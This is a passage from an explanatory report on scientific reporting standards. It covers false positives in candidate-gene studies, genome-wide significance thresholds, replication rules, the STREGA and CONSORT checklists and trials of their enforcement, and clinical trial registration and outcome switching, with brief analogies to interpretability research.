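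A small study can miss a real effect, and in a literature full of small studies, a high proportion of the positive results are false. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate variants, ten of which have a real effect, and each study has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. They should expect one true discovery and about 50 false ones.

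Researchers could also test another variant in the same gene, use another definition of depression or another kind of stress, or analyse men and women separately. With 20 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Journals then favoured the positive results. In the same review, 96 per cent of first reports were significant, compared with 27 per cent of attempts to replicate them. The failed replication attempts had larger samples than the successful ones. If the effects had been real, the larger studies should have succeeded more often.

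### A large test of the depression genes

Border and colleagues identified 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times each. For 16 of them, one variant dominated the literature. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and listed where it later departed from the plan. Its data came mainly from UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health information from half a million British volunteers, and the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, which pools studies from many research groups. The samples totaled 621,214 people, and each analysis included between 62,138 and 443,264 of them.

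The team tried eight measures of depression and five of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty. It set a lenient threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrected for the 16 variants but not for the eight outcomes. Only one variant, in the gene COMT, passed for any outcome. Each copy of one form of this variant was associated with a 1.7 per cent lower score for current depression. With roughly 128 tests, chance alone would produce about 0.4 passing results on average.

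No interaction with adversity passed the threshold. Childhood trauma by itself raised the odds of depression by about 66 per cent, but its effect hardly differed between people with different forms of 5-HTTLPR. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. A test that combined all the measured variants in each gene found an association for one of the 18, DRD2, in the consortium's data, but not for any outcome in UK Biobank.

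This is an absence claim, so the team had to show that its methods would have found real effects. It ran simulations that replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma with coin tosses. Even then, it had an almost 100 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effects that a typical candidate-gene study could plausibly have found. It also tested the 16 strongest variants from the consortium's genome-wide results in UK Biobank. Three replicated, within the range of two to seven that the team had predicted. Interpretability researchers could run a similar check on models with planted objectives.

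### A threshold for a million tests

Once cheap arrays could measure hundreds of thousands of SNPs at once, researchers no longer had to guess which gene mattered. In a genome-wide association study, they test variants across the whole genome one by one. With a million independent tests and a significance threshold of 0.05, they would expect 50,000 false positives.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction. If each of m tests has a probability α of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive among them is at most m × α. To keep this chance at 5 per cent across a million tests, set

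1,000,000 × α = 0.05, so α = 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸.

A variant must have a p-value below 5 in 100 million to count as genome-wide significant. The review *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits Risch and Merikangas with proposing this threshold.

The threshold also requires large studies. An estimated effect must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to reach p = 0.05, and about 5.45 to reach p = 5 × 10⁻⁸. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the same effect at the stricter threshold takes about (5.45/1.96)², or nearly eight, times as many people.

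The figure of one million is an approximation, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and many of the tests partly repeat one another. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used real British genotypes to estimate a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about 700,000 independent tests. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* reduced 7.5 million variants to 431,896 independent tests and set its threshold at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice as lenient as the standard. A fixed convention is useful because a team cannot adjust it after seeing the results, and an editor can quickly check a paper against it.

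Researchers can still argue that their search was narrower. *Increased frequency of rare damaging variants in PLIN4*, a recent study of anorexia, reports a p-value of about 1 × 10⁻⁵ and corrects it for 32 candidate genes instead of a million variants. This correction is legitimate if the researchers searched only those 32 genes, but readers cannot verify that unless the researchers registered the list beforehand. Interpretability research has the same problem when researchers search thousands of SAE features for one that tracks deception.

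### What counts as a replication

A strict threshold guards against chance but not against a flaw in the data, such as a difference in how laboratories handled the patients' and the volunteers' DNA. Geneticists therefore also wanted to see each finding repeated in a second sample, but they did not agree on what counted as a replication. Follow-up studies of DTNBP1, a candidate gene for schizophrenia, had tested different variants from one another, so it was difficult to say whether they confirmed the original finding.

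Two of the NIH's institutes, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, convened a group to settle the question. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, proposed that a replication should:

- have a large enough sample and a sound design;
- test the same variant, or one that is always inherited with it;
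- use a comparable genetic model (for example, the same assumption about whether two copies have twice the effect of one);
- find an effect in the same direction;
- study the same or a very similar population.

The group also wanted a highly significant result, preferably from an analysis that combined the original and new samples.

These conditions remove much of the freedom that made candidate genes look successful. Suppose a gene has 20 independent variants, none of which affects the disease. A team that accepts any significant variant, in either direction, has a 64 per cent chance of "replicating" the finding. If it must find the same variant with an effect in the same direction, its chance falls to 2.5 per cent. According to the textbook chapter *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, the second sample should also be larger than the first, because the variants that pass a strict threshold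 are often those whose effects the first study overestimated by chance.

By 2008, reviewers commonly asked whether a genome-wide paper included a replication. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* objected that results from even powerful, well-designed studies would be very difficult to replicate. Later evidence has been more encouraging. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*, a paper on a large American health study, cites work in which 76 to 85 per cent of known associations replicated in several collections of DNA and medical records. *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* later tested 5,469 associations in All of Us participants and reports that 2,940 (54 per cent) replicated in records from healthcare providers. The 5,469 include associations that the sample was too small to test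 fairly.

Few laboratories could recruit enough people alone, so they formed consortia. Members often share summary statistics, which give an estimated effect and its standard error for each variant, instead of individual genomes. If study i estimates an effect bᵢ with standard error sᵢ, a common way to pool the studies is

pooled effect = Σ(bᵢ/sᵢ²) / Σ(1/sᵢ²),

which gives more weight to the more precise studies. The 2018 depression study combined 135,458 patients with 344,901 other people.

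It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rules, because cheap arrays and large samples arrived at about the same time. Not all researchers adopted the rules. Border and colleagues found that interest in the old candidate genes for depression had not declined, and a US National Institute of Mental Health panel eventually recommended that researchers abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits.

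### What a reporting checklist added

The field's reporting checklist came two years after the replication criteria. *STrengthening the REporting of Genetic Association Studies (STREGA)* (Little, Higgins and colleagues, 2009) expanded 12 of the 22 items on an existing checklist for observational studies. Authors should report, for example, how often their equipment misread a variant, how many samples failed, and whether they processed the samples in batches.

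Under STREGA, authors should also describe any correction they made for differences in ancestry, or state that they made none. Suppose most of a study's patients come from southern Europe and most of its healthy volunteers from the north. Any variant that is more common in the south will appear to be linked to the disease. STREGA does not require a correction, a minimum sample size or a replication, so a candidate-gene study of 345 people could follow every item and still report a false association.

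*Evaluation of the Endorsement of the STrengthening the REporting of Genetic Association* (Nedovic, Panic and colleagues, 2016) examined whether reporting improved in journals that endorsed the STREGA guidelines. Only 29 of 160 genetics journals endorsed STREGA in their instructions to authors. In 18 of these journals, papers adequately reported 63 per cent of the items in 2013, up from 49 per cent in the year before endorsement. In similar journals that never endorsed it, the figure rose from 54 to 56 per cent. The comparison used only one paper per journal in each period, and the journals had chosen whether to endorse. In the endorsing journals, only two of the 18 papers described their statistical methods adequately. Nedovic and colleagues recommended that journals require a completed checklist with each submission.

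### Ancestry and privacy

Most participants in genome-wide studies have European ancestry, and the UK Biobank part of the depression test used only such participants. This limits how far the results apply to other people. A study usually detects a marker that is inherited along with the variant that affects the trait, and the marker may predict that variant poorly in a population with a different pattern of inheritance. A replication in a second European sample cannot reveal this problem. When the All of Us researchers tested known associations in their largest ancestry groups, they left out the group they call admixed American because it had no registered genome-wide studies to replicate.

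Privacy limits how much of the data outsiders can check. The Human Genome Project could publish its sequence freely because nobody needed to know whose DNA it was, but an association study has to link each person's DNA to their health. Even summary tables can reveal who took part. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already has a person's genotype can use a table of how common each variant was among a study's participants to work out whether that person was one of them. Each variant provides very little evidence, but the evidence adds up over many thousands of variants. The NIH responded by removing such tables from the open web, and it restored open access to most of them a decade later.

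Individual records generally remain under controlled access. Researchers apply to use the data for a stated purpose and must agree to conditions, such as not trying to identify anyone. AI developers could use a similar arrangement for evidence they are unwilling to publish.

Researchers can check less with summary statistics than with the underlying records. 5-HTTLPR, the most heavily studied variant in depression research, is a repeated stretch of DNA that standard arrays do not measure, so Border and colleagues had to infer each person's form of it from nearby SNPs. This required individual genotypes, which they had for UK Biobank but not for many of the consortium's studies. As a result, they could not test 5-HTTLPR in their largest sample.

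## The CONSORT checklist for clinical trial reports

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how the groups fare. Most doctors learn about a trial only from its published report. CONSORT, a checklist first published in 1996, sets out what such a report should contain. Researchers have since tested checklists of this kind in randomised experiments, which provide fairly direct evidence on whether the checklists change what authors write.

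### A detail that trial reports left out

Random assignment tends to make the groups alike at the start, but only if nobody interferes with it. In 1948, *The British Medical Journal* published what many regard as the first properly conducted randomised trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis. According to *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, Austin Bradford Hill drew up a random sequence of assignments, and the organisers kept it in sealed envelopes so that the doctors enrolling patients could not know which treatment came next. Hiding the next assignment is called allocation concealment.

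Suppose a drug has no effect, and 80 per cent of mildly ill patients and 40 per cent of severely ill patients recover anyway. If the drug group and the comparison group are each half mild and half severe, 60 per cent of each will recover. But a doctor who can see that the next patient will get the drug may enrol someone with a mild illness and ask a sicker patient to come back later. If the drug group ends up 70 per cent mild and the comparison group 30 per cent mild, their recovery rates will be 68 and 52 per cent, so the drug will appear to work.

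Researchers first measured the effect of poor concealment in 1995, according to *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, a survey of dental trials. The survey cites a later analysis of 804 trials by Wood and colleagues, in which trials without concealment estimated benefits 17 per cent higher on average. The difference was 31 per cent for subjective outcomes and 9 per cent for objective ones. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* found a similar overestimate in physical therapy trials, but notes that other biases in the same trials may have contributed.

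Before 1996, authors had no agreed checklist that included concealment. If a report said only that patients were "randomly assigned", readers could not tell whether the assignments had been kept in sealed envelopes or pinned to the clinic wall. The omission was still common ten years later. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, cite a sample of 616 trials from December 2006. Of these reports, 75 per cent gave no method for concealing the assignments, 66 per cent gave no method for generating the random sequence, and 47 per cent did not define the main outcome.

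### The checklist and the flow diagram

Two groups proposed standards for trial reports in 1994. Trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors then built on both proposals to write the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, or CONSORT. The checklist had 21 items in 1996, and revisions raised the number to 22 in 2001, 25 in 2010 and 30 in 2025. The 2001 revision took account of new evidence that trials that reported particular details poorly tended to have biased results. A companion document gives the reason for each item and examples of good reporting.

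The current checklist has separate items for how the researchers generated the random sequence, how they concealed it, and whether the staff who enrolled patients had access to it. Like MIAME, CONSORT calls for disclosure but sets no minimum for quality. A team that left the sequence where enrolling staff could see it could satisfy the concealment item by reporting that. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that the checklist should not be used as a quality assessment instrument.

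CONSORT also calls for a diagram showing how participants moved through enrolment, assignment, follow-up and analysis. For each group, authors give the number of people assigned, the number who received the intended treatment and the number analysed for the main outcome. They also list everyone lost or excluded after assignment, with reasons.

These exclusions can create an apparent effect by themselves. Suppose 100 patients take a useless drug, 100 take a placebo, and 50 in each group recover. If 20 of the drug patients who are not improving drop out and the researchers leave them out of the analysis, the drug's recovery rate becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the placebo. A reader who sees only the two percentages will think the drug works, but the diagram would show that 20 patients are missing from the drug group.

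The 2016 study by Hopewell and colleagues was itself a randomised trial, with manuscripts in place of patients. Its flow diagram shows what happened to the 357 manuscripts that authors registered. The team lost 33 when two journals withdrew, and randomly assigned the other 324 to groups of 166 and 158. It then excluded 72 manuscripts from the first group and 55 from the second, mostly because these did not report randomised trials, and analysed the remaining 94 and 103. Readers can see that the trial lost 39 per cent of its sample after assignment, and why. An interpretability study could account for its prompts in the same way, from the number written to the number analysed.

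### The 2025 revision

To update the checklist, the CONSORT group reviewed published criticisms and asked 317 people, most often statisticians and other methods specialists, to rate possible changes through a three-round online survey. 290 people completed the last round. Thirty invited experts discussed the results over two days in March 2023, and the new version came out in April 2025. The group added seven items, fully revised three and deleted one.

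Several of the additions concern what happened during the trial rather than what the researchers had planned. Authors should now describe how they actually delivered the treatment, how they looked for harms, whom they included in each analysis and how they handled missing data. Under a revised item, they should also report important changes made after the trial began, including outcomes they had not specified in advance.

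A new section on open science brings together registration, access to the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) and statistical analysis plan, data sharing, and funding and conflicts of interest. Under the new data-sharing item, authors should say where and how others can get de-identified data on individual participants, the statistical code and any other materials. Authors still don't have to share any of these. Hopewell and colleagues describe full sharing of data and code as a "higher level of transparency" and recommend that authors say whether they are sharing or plan to.

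### What endorsement achieved

More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012. That year Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, published the largest assessment of the effects of endorsement. *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review looked at 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four further questions about blinding (who knew which treatment each patient was getting) and a total score.

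Their main comparison was between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that did not. For each item they calculated a ratio:

share of trials reporting the item adequately in endorsing journals ÷ the same share in other journals.

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes, but only five differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1 per cent level. Four of these five were for single items, and the table shows them alongside two items that did not differ.

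| Item | Ratio | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

The fifth was the total score, which was 0.68 standard deviations higher in endorsing journals. Concealment had the largest ratio, but only 45 per cent of trials in endorsing journals described it adequately, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere.

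These comparisons cannot show that CONSORT caused the difference. None of the evaluations assigned journals at random, and only four of the 53 publications describing them reported any adjustment for other differences between the journals. A journal that endorses CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. The evaluations also varied widely in method, field and results. The difference for scientific background was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers left out evaluations that did not fit their definition of endorsement.

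That definition was broad. A journal counted as an endorser if it required a completed checklist, but also if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors or published a supportive editorial. The reviewers had too little information to tell which journals checked whether authors complied. In a shorter version of the review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), they disclose that three of them had led the development of CONSORT from the beginning. Even so, they conclude only that endorsement may make reports more complete. They add that reporting remains "sub-optimal" and that journals have not sent authors a clear message. The evidence for other checklists is weaker. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* cites a review of nine other guidelines that was inconclusive about whether endorsement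 helped.

### Experiments on enforcement

If endorsement is too weak, a journal could require a completed checklist. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this with the ARRIVE guidelines, a similar list for animal research. The trial, known as IICARus, randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015. For half of them, the journal told the authors by email that the manuscript could not advance until they completed an ARRIVE checklist and gave the page where they had addressed each item. The other half went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment.

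The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Trained assessors, who did not know which group each manuscript belonged to, scored them against the 38 parts of the guidelines. No manuscript in either group complied with all of them. Full compliance was the trial's main outcome, but it was a demanding one, and the journal's staff had expected the rate to be close to zero. In the checklist group, the median manuscript complied with 39.5 per cent of the relevant parts, compared with 36.8 per cent in the other group.

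Only one of the 38 parts clearly improved. The share of manuscripts that described the animals' living conditions, such as food, water and lighting, rose from 52 to 74 per cent. This information is useful but has less bearing on bias than blinding does. The share that reported whether the person measuring the results was blinded hardly changed (18.8 and 19.2 per cent). A larger share of the checklist group reported random assignment (42 per cent against 29 per cent), but the team did not test that difference for significance. The trial could reliably detect only large changes in a single part, such as a rise from 30 to 50 per cent, so it does not rule out smaller gains.

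The journal also enforced the checklist less strictly than its email implied. Staff could have stopped a manuscript that lacked a checklist, but they only asked a second time and then let it through. The journal never received a checklist for 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

Other inexpensive measures have done little better. In their 2016 trial, Hopewell and colleagues gave authors at 46 journals an online tool that built a checklist for their type of trial. Authors in the control group could use only the part that drew a flow diagram. In almost a quarter of cases, authors misidentified which version of CONSORT applied. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, instead emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important and often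 neglected items and asked them to check each one. They tried this on trial reports at seven journals and on protocols at one. Neither experiment found a clear improvement. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and already busy, may not want another task, and may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, describe a more intensive approach at *BMJ Open*. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well read 12 manuscripts and checked eight core items, including concealment. He wrote a report for each manuscript that listed what was missing, asked the authors to add it, and gave examples of good wording. The editor sent them the report with the peer reviews. Another 12 manuscripts had ordinary peer review.

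The table shows the average share of assessed items that papers reported adequately in each of the five experiments (the median for IICARus). The items differ between rows, so the two figures in a row can be compared only with each other.

| What the journal did | Papers analysed | Usual process | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked authors for a checklist (Hair and colleagues) | 672 | 36.8% | 39.5% |
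| Gave authors a tailored checklist (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 | 47% | 51% |
| Reminded reviewers of trial reports (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Reminded reviewers of trial protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| Had an expert check each paper (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 71% | 88% |

The expert's reports improved manuscripts by 1.43 items out of eight (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), after adjustment for their starting scores. This is the only clear success in the table, but it comes from a very small trial with one checker at one journal. *BMJ Open* rejected six of the 24 manuscripts after peer review, so the team had to estimate how their authors would have revised them. The benefit would disappear if all three rejected manuscripts in the control group had become perfect and the three in the other group had not improved at all.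 That is unlikely, because eight of the nine manuscripts that authors revised after an expert check did improve.

Some further evidence supports active checking. *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies* reports that manuscripts improved in an earlier randomised trial that added a reviewer to look for missing checklist items. Researchers disagree about how much they improved. Blanco and colleagues call the effect slightly positive and smaller than the trial's authors had hoped, while Speich and colleagues count it as a strong improvement. Hair and colleagues also cite two studies that found better reporting after the *Nature* journals introduced a mandatory checklist with substantial editorial involvement, although these studies compared papers from before and after the change and did not assign them at random.

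Active checking takes time. The student at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes checking each manuscript for only eight items. *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 papers a year on live animals when IICARus began. At that rate, checking a year's papers would take 7,250 hours, or roughly four full-time employees' work. The journal *Trials* has nevertheless appointed expert reviewers to do this kind of checking.

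### Box-ticking

A common objection to checklists is that they reward authors for filling in a form. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information*, looked for this problem in 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that required a CONSORT checklist. Six trials needed a special version of the checklist, for example because the researchers had assigned whole groups of people instead of individuals, but none had used it. The team compared the other six papers with their checklists on six core items, and only one paper fully matched its checklist.

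In one of the mismatches, the authors had ticked the item on allocation concealment. In their paper, they wrote that someone had picked a card blindly for each participant, which does not establish that the assignment stayed hidden until the participant had joined the trial. The authors may have believed they had addressed the item. Blanco and colleagues think that some authors misunderstand the items, and that a completed form may falsely reassure editors.

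The checklist does make omissions easier to notice. Without one, a reader may never notice that a paper does not mention concealment. When concealment is a numbered item and the authors have given a page number for it, anyone can check that page for the information. The 2018 study was possible because the three journals publish authors' checklists. When a journal keeps them private, outsiders can still look for missing items in the paper but cannot see what the authors claimed to have reported.

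However, visibility helps only if someone looks, and nobody at the journal did in IICARus. Any checklist for interpretability research could have the same problem.

Some of the confusion comes from the wording of the items, which is easier to fix. The 2010 checklist included the item "If done, who was blinded", and Blanco and colleagues suspected that researchers reporting unblinded trials took "if done" as permission to say nothing about blinding. They proposed deleting the phrase, and the 2025 version of the item omits it.

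### Recent measurements

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to check 21,041 openly available trial reports against the 2010 checklist. On average, reports from 1966 to 1990, before CONSORT existed, contained 27 per cent of the items, and reports from 2010 to 2024 contained 57 per cent. The audit had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of CONSORT from other changes in medical publishing over those decades. Across the whole period, only 16 per cent of reports described how the researchers implemented and concealed the treatment assignments, and 2 per cent said where to find the protocol.

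Smaller surveys show wide differences between fields. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis*, a 2025 survey of trials in a rare group of diseases, found that the median report met 83 per cent of the items. *Global mapping of randomized controlled trials in dentistry* (2024) found that 52 per cent of reports did not describe the mechanism for assigning patients.

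Authors have adopted the flow diagram, which an editor can easily see is missing, more readily than the items on randomisation. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions*, a 2026 survey of trials in people with mild memory and thinking problems, found that 95 per cent of reports accounted for the flow of participants but only 33 per cent described allocation concealment.

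Language models could greatly reduce the work of checking items that are buried in the text. Srinivasan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones. Human reviewers examined its assessments of 70 articles and judged 81 per cent correct and another 10 per cent partly correct. A common error was marking an item as missing when there was nothing to report. If a paper did not mention changes to the protocol, for example, the model could not distinguish a trial with no changes from one with undisclosed changes, so the team dropped four such items from its analysis. Like the automatic scoring at ArrayExpress, the model checked only whether each item was present, not whether it was accurate.

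## Registering clinical trials before they start

A reporting checklist such as CONSORT cannot help with a trial that nobody publishes, and it gives readers no way to verify that the researchers chose their main outcome before they saw the data. Registration addresses both problems by making the plan public before the trial starts, so outsiders can compare it with what the researchers published. Medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and US law followed in 2007.

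### Hidden trials and switched outcomes

Researchers publish positive results much more readily than negative ones, a tendency called publication bias. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case. Suppose 100 teams each test a useless treatment. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about five will find an effect by chance. If only those five publish, the 95 correct results stay in file drawers and the journals contain only false findings, even if all five reports follow every item on a reporting checklist.

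The second problem, outcome switching, arises within a single trial. A heart trial might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and quality of life, each at several dates. The team should name one of these in advance as the primary outcome, which decides whether the treatment worked, and list the others as secondary outcomes. If the treatment does nothing and the trial has 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64 per cent, as it was for the 20 genetic variants. About half of these chance results would make the treatment look harmful, so the chance of at least one that makes it look beneficial is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.975²⁰). Outcomes in a real trial usually overlap, which lowers these figures, but a team can also choose among time points, subgroups and definitions, which raises them. If the team then presents the best result as its primary outcome,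 readers will see one successful test and not the other 19.

### What the regulator's files showed

Publication bias is difficult to measure because unpublished trials are hard to find. But the FDA has an unusually complete set of trial records. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency also receives the protocols before the trials begin.

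In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used FDA files to check the literature on 12 antidepressants. They identified 74 trials with 12,564 patients, searched for a matching publication for each trial, and compared the published outcome with the FDA's assessment.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
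|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journals presented 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94 per cent, as positive. In the FDA's files, 51 per cent of trials were positive. The published trials also overstated the drugs' average benefit over placebo by 32 per cent, and by between 11 and 69 per cent for individual drugs. The drugs still outperformed placebo in the full data.

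Classifying the 11 trials in the middle of the table took some judgement, since the team had to decide whether each article conveyed a positive result. The 22 missing trials required no such judgement, but the team could not tell whether the companies had never submitted them or the journals had turned them down.

### How registration became compulsory

A 1997 US law created a public registry for trials of treatments for serious diseases, which opened as the website ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the leading general medical journals, announced that its member journals would publish a trial only if its investigators had registered it in advance. The requirement began in 2005, and registrations rose by 73 per cent within five months that year.

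The editors' rule covers only trials that somebody wants to publish in those journals. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal duty for many trials and required the responsible party, usually the sponsor, to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are generally due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. They should therefore become public even if no journal accepts the paper.

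Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, list what an entry must contain:

- the purpose of the study;
- its design;
- who can take part;
- where it is taking place and whether it is still recruiting;
- its primary and secondary outcomes.

The outcomes have to be specific to be useful, such as "pain on a 100-point scale at 12 weeks." A team that registers only "pain" can choose a scale and date later. Investigators can amend an entry, but the site keeps earlier versions, so anyone can look up the outcomes on record when the trial began.

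Most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry in July 2024 were outside the legal requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law exempts observational studies, studies of behavioural treatments, and phase 1 trials, which are the earliest tests of a drug in people. The detailed regulations came into force only in January 2017, ten years after the act.

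Universities have been slow to follow even the basic principle. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after the editors' rule. Investigators had registered 64 per cent in advance and posted summary results for 46 per cent.

### Fewer positive results

Erick Turner, who led the antidepressant study, later repeated it with four newer drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of these drugs. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Published results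 overstated the newer drugs' benefit by half as much as they had for the older drugs.

Six of the negative trials were never published, five of them trials of vilazodone. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, were pooled in one positive article, which handled patients who dropped out differently from the method planned. Pooling alone would not have made the result significant. Anyone with the original analysis plan could have spotted the change, so a registry entry that lists only outcomes gives incomplete protection.

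Turner's team thinks the new rules played a major role in the improvement. But antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials, and the team accepts that substantial improvement might have happened without the rules.

Kaplan and Irvin found a larger change in heart research. They reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8 per cent) did. All of the later trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

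The secondary results are their best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been able to choose their primary outcome at the end, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

This is still a before-and-after comparison, with no unregistered trials from after 2000 to show what would have happened without the rule. Anything else that changed around the same time could have contributed. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations. For example, a switch from placebos to tougher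 comparison treatments would have made success harder, but about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60 and 64 per cent). They say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

Their tables suggest that the primary outcomes also changed. Sixteen of the 30 early trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often change without saving lives. Only four of the later trials did. The different outcomes account for some of the early successes but probably not for the whole decline, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

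Kaplan and Irvin's study is also a weaker test of registration before the start than it appears from its headline numbers, because they counted a trial as registered if its entry existed before the results were published. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of these teams had probably begun enrolling patients by the time they registered. They may well have declared their outcomes before seeing any results.

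### Checking papers against the registry

Registering outcomes restrains authors only if somebody checks the paper against the registration. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as CONSORT endorsers. The team took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, for the 38 of 67 trials with no such protocol public, from the last registry entry before the start. It then searched the paper for each planned outcome and for any new ones.

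CONSORT allows authors to change their outcomes if they say so and give reasons, so the team counted any declared change as correct reporting. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers left out 45 per cent of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying they were new.

The team sent the journal a short factual letter about each of the 58 trials, within the journal's deadline and word limit.

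| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

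The *BMJ* published the letters it received as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted, mostly alongside replies from the trials' authors, and did not comment itself. *Annals* put the letters it received online but restricted further discussion.

Some of the editors' replies were hard to reconcile with the findings. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their papers included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry, but this took COMPare's trained assessors between one and seven hours per trial. In comments to journalists, the journal disputed the team's coding of a hepatitis C trial. It said that the paper reported the level of virus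 at week four, but the journal had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended, which was the planned outcome.

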